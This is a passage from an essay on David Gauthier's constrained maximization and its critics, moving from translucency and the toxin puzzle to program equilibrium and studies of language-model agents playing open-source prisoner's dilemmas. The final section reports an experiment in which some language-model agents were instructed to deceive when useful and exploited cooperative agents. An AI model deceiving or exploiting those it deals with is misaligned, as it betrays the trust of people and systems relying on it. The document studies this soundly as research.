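Other ways of modelling translucency lead to different conditions. In *Translucent Players* (2014), Capraro and Halpern consider someone who intends to cooperate and wonders whether to defect instead. She believes that her partner will notice the change of plan with probability α and then defect too, and that an unsuspecting partner will cooperate with probability β. With the standard payoffs, cooperating gives her 2β and defecting gives her 1 + 2(1 − α)β. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if αβ is at least 1/2. For example, if she expects 80% of people to cooperate, she must believe the chance of detection is at least 62.5%.

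At least half of the others must cooperate in this model even when detection is certain, whereas Gauthier's condition has no such minimum. This is because Capraro and Halpern's player can't tell defectors from cooperators beforehand, so she has to cooperate with both or neither. Gauthier's agents do well in a hostile population only because they can withhold cooperation from defectors. His argument thus requires them to be good judges of others as well as easy to read.

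### Why not imitate the disposition?

An egoist may reply that he only needs to seem like a constrained maximizer. Others would then cooperate with him, and he could exploit them, getting 3 where sincere cooperators get 2.

In the calculation, a straightforward maximizer who successfully imitates a constrained one raises *q*. When half the population is constrained, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a constrained maximizer averages 1.3 on the standard payoffs and a straightforward one averages 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, the averages become 1.25 and 1.3, so a fairly small improvement in imitation is enough to make deceit the better policy.

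Gauthier answers that the ability to detect other people's dispositions is part of what makes constraint rational. Someone who neglects this ability may find that constraint doesn't benefit them, but he thinks the neglect is irrational, not the constraint. This is reasonable advice to a person whose judgement would improve with effort, but it doesn't show that the effort will succeed, because imitators have just as much reason to practise. Judging people carefully also takes time, and a constrained maximizer gains little from it when straightforward maximizers are rare. If everyone relaxes for this reason, *q* rises and imitation becomes worthwhile again. A population might therefore settle at a mixture in which some imitators survive.

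There is some evidence that people reveal their intentions without meaning to. Capraro and Halpern mention that deception tends to show in the face and body, for example in enlarged pupils, and that professional poker players watch one another for such signs. They also cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous in experiments and less likely to litter. They think the pictures make people feel more translucent. In their view, people learn from everyday life to expect that others will sense a planned defection, and carry this expectation into anonymous laboratory games, where it arguably doesn't apply.

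That would explain some cooperation, but it helps Gauthier less than it seems to. Experiments with pictures of eyes show how people behave when they feel observed, not how accurately observers can judge them. If people overestimate how visible their intentions are, they cooperate because of a mistake that a clear-headed egoist would correct. In Capraro and Halpern's example of bodily signs, a partner senses the defector's guilt, but Hume's knave may not feel any. Such signs would then expose people with a conscience more reliably than the egoist Gauthier is addressing.

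Gauthier could reply that pretending for a lifetime is hard, and that the easiest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. This is plausible for many people, but the strength of the reply depends on how transparent people are, how common constrained maximizers are and how much people gain by cheating, all of which vary by setting. Sugden notes that Gauthier supports his estimates of the first two with informal speculation, and sees "some signs of stress" in an argument that combines perfect reasoners in an abstract game with empirical claims about real people.

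### When the others are choosing too

The derivation treats *r* as a fact about the world to which an agent adjusts. Gauthier says that the agent takes other people's dispositions as fixed and works out her own best one. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel asks what happens if an agent believes that some other people's dispositions depend on hers. Similarly, Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning applies to a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. He finds that if two rational actors confront each other, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

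One can see the difficulty by treating the choice of a disposition as a game in its own right. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the standard payoffs give these averages, with Row's first:

| | Column is constrained | Column is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Row is constrained** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **Row is straightforward** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

The players now face an *assurance game* instead of a prisoner's dilemma, because each is willing to cooperate if she can be sure that the other will. If Column is constrained, Row does better by being constrained too, and if Column is straightforward, so should Row be. Both pairs of matching dispositions are therefore Nash equilibria. Row should choose constraint only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Column will, and Column has to make the same judgment about her. Both prefer 1.8 to 1, which gives them a reason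 to hope for the better equilibrium, but constraint still isn't the best choice for a player who is confident that the other will be straightforward.

Even so, Gauthier has made progress if the detection premise holds. In the original game, Row should defect whatever she expects the other player to do, but in this one, a reasonable degree of trust is enough to make constraint worthwhile. Uzan-Milofsky reports that in the 1990s Gauthier himself came to think the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point for a theory of rational cooperation, which had to solve an assurance game instead.

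### Groups that cannot shut anyone out

With two players, a constrained maximizer excludes a straightforward one by defecting. She loses nothing by this, because defection is also her best reply to him. Larger groups are different, as Sobel shows with a dilemma for three people called Row, Column and Level. Its payoffs differ from those in the standard table. Defection is strictly dominant for each of them, and if all three defect, they each get 2. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, Level is a straightforward one, and everyone knows this.

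Level will defect, but if Row and Column cooperate, each of them gets 3. That is more than the 2 they would get if everyone defected, so the second condition in Gauthier's definition holds, and they both cooperate even though they know Level is taking advantage of them. Level would end up with less if he became a constrained maximizer, because he would then have to cooperate too, and defection is dominant.

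Row can't copy Level. If she became a straightforward maximizer, Column would be the only cooperator left and would get 1, so he would defect too and Row's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Constraint is therefore better for Row and Column, whose cooperation depends on each other's, while straightforward maximization is better for Level. Perfect detection does not help here, because Row and Column have made no mistake about Level. Sobel concludes that Gauthier's argument for transparent agents is wrong. He thinks the argument for straightforward maximization that Gauthier rejects is also flawed, but that a more modest version can be sound for an individual with the right expectations and payoffs.

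Row and Column's arrangement is a counterexample to Gauthier's claim that arrangements which fail to exclude straightforward maximizers will break down and leave no benefits to share. In *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?* (1996), Sobel adds that constrained maximizers, as Gauthier defines them, need not be disposed to keep others from sharing the benefits of their cooperation. One could change the definition so that they cooperate only if everybody does. Level would then have a reason to join in, if he believed them. But whenever they met someone who refused to change, Row and Column would each have to give up 1 to carry out their policy, like the bystander who loses by punishing a cheat.

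Uzan-Milofsky describes athletes who agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects that a particular competitor will break the agreement, he can't take steroids against that competitor and stay clean against the rest. Similarly, a person who withholds her share of taxes from cheats also withholds it from everyone who pays. People who share a road or a lighthouse can exclude a straightforward maximizer only by some further means, which takes resources. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that Gauthier has achieved much if he has replaced Hobbes's system of enforcement with a system of exclusion.

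## Whether a useful disposition makes the act rational

Suppose Gauthier's argument so far is right. Row and Column read each other well, both have become constrained maximizers because it benefits them, and Column has cooperated as a result. Row now has to make her move. Nobody will find out what she does, and the two will never meet again. She gets 2 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects. Gauthier thinks it is rational for her to cooperate.

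On the standard theory, a useful disposition does not make the act rational. As Mintoff (1993) formulates the theory in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Row should choose as a straightforward maximizer does, whatever her disposition. A defender of this rule can agree that Row was right to become a constrained maximizer, since that was the most profitable thing she could do at the time, and disagree only about what she should do now.

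To get from the disposition to the act, Gauthier needs the further principle that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics call this the *inheritance principle*. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, traces the talk of inherited rationality to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If the principle is false, Gauthier may have shown the Foole why he should want to be someone who keeps covenants, but not that it is rational to keep a covenant when breaking it would be to his advantage.

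### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a thought experiment that isolates this step. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable device will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. You may not use tricks such as hiring someone to force you to drink.

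Suppose the million is worth 10 to you and the illness −1. You get 9 if you form the intention to drink and then drink, 10 if you form it and don't drink, and 0 if you do neither. In the afternoon, not drinking will leave you better off by 1 whether or not you have the money, and you already know this at midnight. Kavka concluded that you cannot form the intention, because intentions depend on reasons for acting and you expect to have no reason to drink. So you don't get the million, although you would happily be ill for a day to get it.

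MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* that Kavka found the same structure in nuclear deterrence. In this case, a government wants only to minimize harm. A sincere intention to retaliate would probably prevent an attack, but if the attack came anyway, retaliating would just kill more people. It therefore seems irrational for the government not to form the intention, yet forming it seems to mean planning an irrational act.

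Row resembles the person with the toxin, because Column cooperates in response to what Row intends. Row's cooperation benefits Column, while drinking the toxin benefits nobody. This difference would matter to someone who cared about Column, but not to an egoist.

### Parfit's coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit rejects the inheritance principle. He thinks that acting on a disposition can be irrational even when having it is in our interest and it is rational to cause ourselves to have it.

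In his main example, two people live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One of them has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats, so that he can enslave the other. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores all threats. She manages this, and can reasonably expect it to protect her. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

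She had good reason to acquire her disposition, so Gauthier at first accepted that it was rational for her to ignore the threat and die. He later held that she should act on the disposition only if she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better, and the fatal threat removes that reason.

Parfit then supposes that she would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer. In this version, acquiring the disposition has made her life go better overall, so by the revised principle she should still keep the coconut and let the bomb go off. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, so if she gives in she will soon be free. He sees no reason why she should give up her life to stay true to a disposition merely because it once saved her.

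Gauthier could narrow the principle again, so that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it benefits the agent. She may then hand over the coconut. But Parfit argues that this version fails in the cases Gauthier cares about most. Being trustworthy benefits Row while she is negotiating agreements, because other people then want to know how she is disposed. If she can break her promise quickly and secretly, with no new agreement under negotiation, being trustworthy lowers her payoff by 1 and gains her nothing. She would do better to become a straightforward maximizer just long enough to defect. Similarly, the intention to drink the toxin is worth a million at midnight but no longer benefits the agent by the afternoon.

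Parfit's other example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so that the acts have only bad effects. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that the acts are still rational, as the inheritance principle implies, and points out that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims.

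A defender could restrict the principle to dispositions that work through an agent's reasoning, which would exclude a drugged frenzy. The restriction wouldn't exclude the threat-ignorer's disposition, because she knows what she is doing.

Parfit also asks why anyone should accept Gauthier's theory. Gauthier originally argued that the standard theory itself tells us to believe his theory instead, because we would do better if we believed it. Parfit replies, crediting Shelly Kagan, that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, since the two are incompatible, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it tells us to believe. Gauthier later stopped relying on the standard theory, but Parfit thinks he still showed only that his view would be useful to believe. A useful belief can be false, as it would be if a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody acts rationally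 unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

Dean thinks Gauthier can escape Kagan's objection. Constrained maximization and the standard theory give the same advice about *parametric* choices, in which the agent treats her surroundings as fixed. They differ only about some *strategic* choices, in which other people respond to her. If choosing a policy for life is a parametric choice, the standard theory could be right about that choice even if constrained maximization is the correct theory overall. Dean admits that this leaves the more general problem of showing why it matters that people who follow the standard theory do worse by its own measure.

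### After the other player has cooperated

MacIntosh (1991) raises another objection in *Preference's Progress*, where he grants Gauthier the inheritance principle and uses it against him. He divides a single prisoner's dilemma into stages in which the players settle their dispositions, then examine each other's, and then choose whether to cooperate. Column responds to Row's disposition but not to her move, which he can't see.

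Before Column chooses, a cooperative disposition is worth 2 to Row and a straightforward one is worth 1, because he will cooperate only if he sees that she is disposed to. Once he has cooperated, her disposition can no longer influence him. It only makes her cooperate and get 2, whereas a disposition to defect would get her 3. So if a disposition is rational when it maximizes her payoff, the rational one is now the disposition to defect, and by the inheritance principle it is rational to act on that disposition. Column can work this out in advance, so he defects and both get 1.

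MacIntosh tries several versions of Gauthier's principle. On one version, an act is rational if it fits the disposition that does best overall; on another, it is rational if it honours a commitment that Row had to make to gain an earlier advantage. Each version has the same difficulty, because Row can apply the principle again after Column has moved and get a different answer. At best she has two conflicting commitments, and the later one is based on her new circumstances.

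An irrevocable disposition would secure cooperation, but the reasoning that led Row to adopt it would now lead her to drop it if she could. MacIntosh concludes that she cooperates because the disposition forces her to, not because cooperating is rational. Parfit similarly denies that having a disposition too strong to overcome makes it rational to act on it.

Mark Vorobej applied the same reasoning to deterrence. Before an attack, the government does best with a policy of retaliation, but afterwards it does best with restraint, so retaliating would be irrational. If nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, as Gauthier holds, then the government could not rationally intend to retaliate even before the attack. Gauthier answered that the government had already allowed for the possibility that deterrence would fail when it chose its policy, so reconsidering would mean counting the same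 harms twice. MacIntosh disagrees because the government originally weighed those harms against the chance of preventing an attack, and that chance is gone once the attack has happened.

### Judging the procedure instead of the act

Gauthier's main reply is that the standards of rationality apply to how a person deliberates, and to her acts only as results of that deliberation. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collection of the same name, Hurley reports that Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how well, on the whole, it guides a person towards the best results. In the toxin puzzle, a person who makes a plan and sticks to it gets 9, while one who reconsiders whenever carrying out her plan would make her worse off gets 0.

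This rejects the premise that an act is rational only if the agent has no better option when she acts. It also gives Gauthier an answer to the reversion argument. Row's decision to reconsider is part of a way of deliberating, and people known to deliberate that way get 1 instead of 2. But MacIntosh argues that the same problem arises for ways of deliberating, because before the attack it is best to be someone who stands by her policies, and after it, someone who reconsiders them.

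In his work on deterrence, Gauthier also argued that one can't consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. The philosopher David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Parfit supports Lewis by separating what a policy needs to succeed from its side effects. You get the million for intending to drink, so drinking is only an unwelcome side effect of becoming the sort of person who gets the money. You can think it worthwhile to become that sort of person and still consider the drinking irrational.

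According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory was meant to justify carrying out both assurances and threats, while his 1994 theory covers only assurances. The later test is whether carrying out a plan leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. By this test, you should drink the toxin, because 9 is better than 0, and Row should cooperate, because 2 is better than 1. A government whose deterrent has failed should not retaliate, because it would end up worse off than if it had never made the threat.

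These verdicts are more believable, but Gauthier can no longer say that a disposition is rational whenever it is the most profitable one to adopt, since an intention to retaliate may be the most profitable. His new test also counts past benefits, so Parfit's revised example seems to raise the same problem for it. The threat-ignorer who would have died years ago without her policy has still gained from it, even if the bomb now kills her.

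### Resolute choice

In McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, resolute people carry out a plan even when they would choose differently if starting afresh. He contrasts them with *sophisticated* choosers, who predict that they will abandon a plan and so never start it unless they can bind themselves. Odysseus was sophisticated when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens, whereas a resolute Odysseus would have sailed past untied. Mintoff notes that players in the prisoner's dilemma cannot bind themselves as Odysseus did.

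McClennen rejects *separability*, the premise that the best way to continue a plan from any point is whatever would be best for someone who arrived there without a plan. A resolute Row gives weight to the fact that cooperating completes the plan that persuaded Column to cooperate. McClennen defends being resolute by its results. A resolute person collects the million and drinks the toxin for a total of 9, while a sophisticated person who can't bind herself gets 0.

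It is harder to explain what Row wants when she makes her choice. If she still prefers the outcome worth 3, she is acting against her preference, and a critic will ask what reason she has to do so. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences, she is doing what she now wants most and is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

MacIntosh takes the second option and says his account can be read as elaborating and defending McClennen's. Before the game, Row has reason to acquire new preferences because Column will cooperate with someone who has them. She then cooperates because she wants to. The reversion argument doesn't apply, because by the time Column has moved she no longer wants to exploit him. MacIntosh keeps the standard theory of rational action but rejects the premise that an agent's preferences are fixed while she reasons about what to do.

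Row has to choose her new preferences carefully. Suppose both players now rank mutual cooperation first and exploiting the other second, valuing these at 3 and 2. If they move in secret and Row thinks Column is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating and defecting are both worth 1.5 to her. MacIntosh therefore has her prefer to cooperate with people whose preferences are like hers and to defect against everyone else, including people who cooperate unconditionally.

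MacIntosh's solution works only if people can change what they want because the change would benefit them. In the toxin puzzle, you would have to acquire a real desire to drink something that makes you ill, which most people can't do at will. Cooperation also stops being a constraint on maximizing. MacIntosh accepts this because he thinks a moral act can be one the agent wants to do.

### Agreed outcomes instead of best replies

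Gauthier later replaced constrained maximization with a different theory. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, Gauthier (2013) compares two similar interactions, one in which maximizers reach such an outcome and one in which they don't. He argues that rational agents work together to bring about an agreed outcome instead of looking for their best replies to one another. In passages that Hurley quotes, he calls it a "dogma" that individual actions must maximize to be rational, and denies that fully rational people would forgo benefits that some of them could have had without making the others worse off.

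Mutual defection is the only outcome in the standard table that is not Pareto-optimal. The two outcomes in which one player exploits the other are Pareto-optimal, because the victim can't do better without the exploiter doing worse. So Gauthier also needs a fairness condition. He compares each person's share of the possible gains and makes the smallest share as large as possible. McClennen's theory of full cooperation has a similar condition, which selects the most egalitarian of the Pareto-optimal outcomes. Both conditions favour mutual cooperation here.

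On this theory, Row's reasoning doesn't change after Column cooperates, because the outcome they would agree on is still the one in which both cooperate. Gauthier now rejects the premise that a rational player makes her best reply to what she expects others to do.

There are independent reasons to doubt that premise. Sugden finds similarities between constrained maximization and earlier work on coordination by Schelling and the philosopher David Hodgson. In Hodgson's *Hi-Lo* game, two players each choose Hi or Lo. For example, each gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. Hi seems obviously right, but by best-reply reasoning a player should choose Hi only if she expects the other to, and the same is true of Lo. The players can settle on Hi by asking what they should do together. However, a player in Hi-Lo who expects her partner to choose Hi has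 no reason to choose Lo, whereas Row can gain by defecting when she expects Column to cooperate.

So Row can still ask why the agreed outcome gives *her* a reason to cooperate. If the reason is that she and Column do better as a pair, it depends on a concern for the pair that an egoist doesn't have. If it is that she does better herself, she can reply that she would do better still by defecting.

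In his late essays, Gauthier responds by allowing reasons other than benefit. According to Hurley, he compares morality with friendship. Only a person who acts for her friends' sake can have the benefits of a life of friendship. In the same way, only people who treat a promise as a reason to keep it can have the benefits of a moral life. They can use benefit to evaluate the practice of promising without using it to decide each case. This is a more realistic picture of how trustworthy people think, but it gives up the assumption that benefit is the only reason, which made Gauthier's original project so ambitious. The Foole still recognizes no reason except his own benefit, and the comparison with friendship doesn't show that he is mistaken.

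### Whether Row's situation has changed

MacIntosh thinks that Column's cooperation changes what Row should do, because Row's disposition can no longer gain her anything. Dean disagrees. He accepts that some changes in the world, such as people becoming much harder to read, would make a different policy rational. But Row adopted her policy for exactly the situation she is now in, and he finds it "perverse" to say that a policy becomes wrong merely because the situation it was best for has arisen.

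Dean also compares the cases where each theory seems to go wrong. Row has a chance to exploit Column only if he has misjudged how she will choose, so constrained maximization seems to be bad advice only when someone has made a mistake. Straightforward maximizers get 1 each even if they predict each other perfectly. Parfit would not count this against the standard theory, since it implies that they should acquire better dispositions if they can. He also sees no contradiction in irrationality being rewarded. Dean thinks the importance of the comparison depends on how a theory of rationality should apply to ideal agents and to real ones. Real people often misjudge one another, and the Foole wants to know what to do when someone has trusted him by mistake.

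## Agents that can read each other's decision rule

Gauthier's argument depends on how well people can detect one another's dispositions, and real people are at best translucent. Computer programs that read each other's code can detect dispositions more reliably. A program's disposition is written in its code, so running two programs against each other, or proving a theorem about them, shows exactly how they will behave.

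### Danielson's executable rules

Soon after *Morals by Agreement* appeared, the philosopher Peter Danielson began writing rules like Gauthier's as short programs in Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, partly to show that such rules are coherent. If Row's rule is to do whatever Column does, and Column's is to do whatever Row does, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection fit the rules, so the rules don't determine an outcome. If Row still copies Column but Column's rule is to do the opposite of what Row does, no outcome fits. In 1967 Anatol Rapoport gave such problems as a reason not to let both players have conditional strategies of the same kind.

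Danielson (1988), in *The Visible Hand of Morality*, avoids the problem with a rule called Selfsame Co-operation, which cooperates with anyone committed to the same rule. Suppose Al and Betty both follow it. If Al's program tried to predict Betty's choice, it would loop forever, because her choice depends on his. Instead, it searches Betty's code for an instruction to cooperate with Al if he is committed to Selfsame Co-operation. The program can find this instruction without running it, so the search ends. Danielson points out that a working program proves by example that its rule is coherent.

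Danielson's later book *Artificial Morality* describes tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which "moral robots" do better than amoral ones. Danielson sides with Gauthier and McClennen in the debate about rational constraint, but his work raises a problem for Gauthier, because the most successful rule may not be the one Gauthier had in mind.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

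A *conditional cooperator* cooperates with anyone who cooperates with it. A *reciprocal cooperator*, which Danielson credits to the game theorist Nigel Howard, cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. If a player cooperates with everybody, the conditional cooperator cooperates with her, but the reciprocal cooperator exploits her because she will cooperate anyway.

With the standard payoffs and full knowledge of one another's rules, the row player gets the following:

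| | Always cooperates | Conditional | Reciprocal | Always defects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Conditional** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| **Reciprocal** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The reciprocal cooperator never does worse than the conditional one, and it does better whenever it meets an unconditional cooperator. If no unconditional cooperators are left, the two rules earn the same. In 1988 Danielson claimed that reciprocal cooperation solves the prisoner's dilemma, although he admitted that nobody had yet tested it in a tournament against devious opponents.

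Gauthier's constrained maximizer behaves like a conditional cooperator here, because she doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators. But Gauthier holds that the rational disposition is the one that benefits the agent most, and by that test the reciprocal cooperator has the better disposition. A reciprocal cooperator restrains itself only toward people who would otherwise withhold their cooperation, so it exploits unconditional cooperators. Most people would call it wrong to cheat someone because she is too trusting to retaliate, so it is hard to call the reciprocal cooperator's rule moral without qualification.

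### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, developed a general theory of games between programs that read each other. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to let the other use their disk space. They submit programs to a computer, and each program can read the other before it chooses an action. The computer only runs the programs, unlike a mediator that chooses for the players. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions, so no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

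Tennenholtz's main example is a program that compares its own text with the other program's. It cooperates if the texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects, so Column gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing her program, and they cooperate in a single game with no future rounds or reputation to protect.

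Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem. A program equilibrium can give players any expected payoffs they could reach by randomizing independently over their actions, as long as each player gets at least her minimax payoff. Each program enforces the arrangement by punishing any player whose program differs from the agreed one. As in the repeated game, the equilibria include lopsided arrangements and mutual defection. Readable code thus makes cooperation possible without repetition, but the players still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

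Both players also have to submit exactly the same text. If Column adds a harmless comment to her program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot for this reason. One could give it a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

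### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. If everything provable in this system is true, FairBot cooperates only when its opponent does, so no opponent can exploit it.

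Vladimir Slepnev used a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result is less obvious because each program's behaviour depends on what it can prove about the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent.

Let □A mean "there is a proof of A". *Löb's theorem* says that if arithmetic proves □A → A ("if A is provable, then A is true"), it also proves A itself. Now let A be the statement that Row's program cooperates with Column's, and B the statement that Column's program cooperates with Row's. The proof of mutual cooperation has six steps:

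1. Row's program cooperates if there is a proof that Column's does, so □B → A. For the same reason, □A → B. Arithmetic can prove both statements because they just describe the code.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
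5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. Each program can therefore find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The fifth step can look like a trick, so here is why Löb's theorem is true. Let C stand for "A and B". One can construct a statement L equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic proves "if L is provable, then C", and it also proves that L is provable, so it proves C. By step 4, C is then true. So if L is provable, then C is true, which is equivalent to L. This proves L, so L is provable and C follows.

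A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but FairBot also cooperates with itself if it only checks proofs up to a sufficiently large length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) verified this result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using the proof-checking software Lean. Unlike two CliqueBots, two FairBots written in different programming languages can cooperate.

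A small change to the decision rule can change the outcome. One program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it both defect if they can search far enough for a proof, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Duclaux and colleagues explain this by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code produces this program, so the outcome is swapped too. They also prove that if FairBot meets this program, and both search for proofs up to the same length, FairBot defects and the other cooperates.

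FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which Barasz and colleagues consider a flaw. They propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. The additional check is necessary because a program that provably cooperates with FairBot can prove that both FairBot and an unconditional cooperator will cooperate with it. If it decided only by what it could prove about its opponent's behaviour towards it, it would have to treat them alike.

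Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. They treat this as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends. This is a good reason not to cooperate with everything that counts as an unconditional cooperator. But most people care little about the welfare of viruses, so the example doesn't show that exploiting a trusting person is acceptable.

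### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that doesn't need to prove anything. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action.

The first part keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain averages 1/ε runs, or 100 if ε is 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so two such programs always cooperate with each other.

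To see whether Column could do better with another program, suppose that hers cooperates with probability *y*. Row's then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*y*. With the standard payoffs, Column gets 1, minus 1 if she cooperates, plus 2 if Row does. Her expected payoff is

1 − *y* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*y*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*y*.

If ε is less than 1/2, Column's expected payoff is highest when *y* is 1, so Column does best by cooperating, which earns it 2. If ε is 1%, a program that always defects gets 1.02, and Row gets 0.99.

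Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player. The probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to *w*, the probability of another round. Both must be at least 1/2 for cooperation to be a best reply. In Oesterheld's version, though, the earlier rounds are simulated and the players meet just once.

The program is less fragile than CliqueBot because it responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. But it does not extend easily to larger groups. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with three players, each program has to simulate two others. Every simulation then leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, so the process may never end.

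### Language models as readers and writers of strategies

Reading an opponent's code has been difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 whose entrants could read each other's source code. The analysis went so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored the opponent's code and played randomly. Large language models may be better at this, because they can judge what code is likely to do without proving it.

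Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well language models read strategies. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

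An accuracy of 88% would be enough for Gauthier's purposes in many populations. If a constrained maximizer trusted 88% of other constrained maximizers and 12% of straightforward ones, the ratio would be about 7, and constraint would benefit her if more than about 16% of the population was constrained. But the test was easier than the task she faces. It counted both tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator as cooperative, so a model could get a perfect score without identifying which programs retaliate. The programs also came from a public library, and their authors had no reason to disguise what the programs did.

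In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of the dilemma against each other. There were ten such matches, and between them each agent saw its opponent's program and the results and could rewrite its own program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximize their payoff, a second, cooperative group to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to deceive when it was useful. All three kinds generally earned most when paired with the cooperative agents, whom the others exploited only moderately.

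The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents switched to simple rules similar to tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves. This makes sense in a repeated game, but the experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether readable code would lead language models to cooperate in a single round. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate evolution, a population of cooperative agents could persist, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

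Glass's own experiment is closer to the one-shot case. Its strategies are short texts in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model reads both players' texts and decides which choice the dictator's text implies, given the recipient's. Each strategy plays both roles against every other. With a sum of 60 and Glass's utility function, a strategy's total payoffs from the two roles form a prisoner's dilemma: about 7.5 for taking from one that shares, 6.9 if both share, 4.1 if both take, and 3.4 for sharing with one that takes.

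"Mirror", which shares with those who would share with it, came first of nine strategies. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Mirror shares with unconditional cooperators, so in this tournament a conditional cooperator in Danielson's sense beat the strategies that exploit them. One reason is that another entrant, "Chivalry", treats every player the way that player would treat an unconditional cooperator, so strategies that exploit unconditional cooperators lose Chivalry's cooperation. Glass calculates that exploiting unconditional cooperators benefits a strategy only if they outnumber protectors like Chivalry by more than about five to one.

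With the standard payoffs, a reciprocal cooperator gains 1 from each person it exploits and loses 1 for each protector who defects against it, so exploitation is worthwhile whenever trusting people outnumber protectors. Protectors also lose 1 each time they refuse to cooperate with an exploiter who would have cooperated with them, so, like the bystanders in repeated games, they need a reason to refuse. Glass's result also depends on the nine strategies in the tournament, just as tit-for-tat's success depended on the programs it met.

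### When a player can change her program unseen

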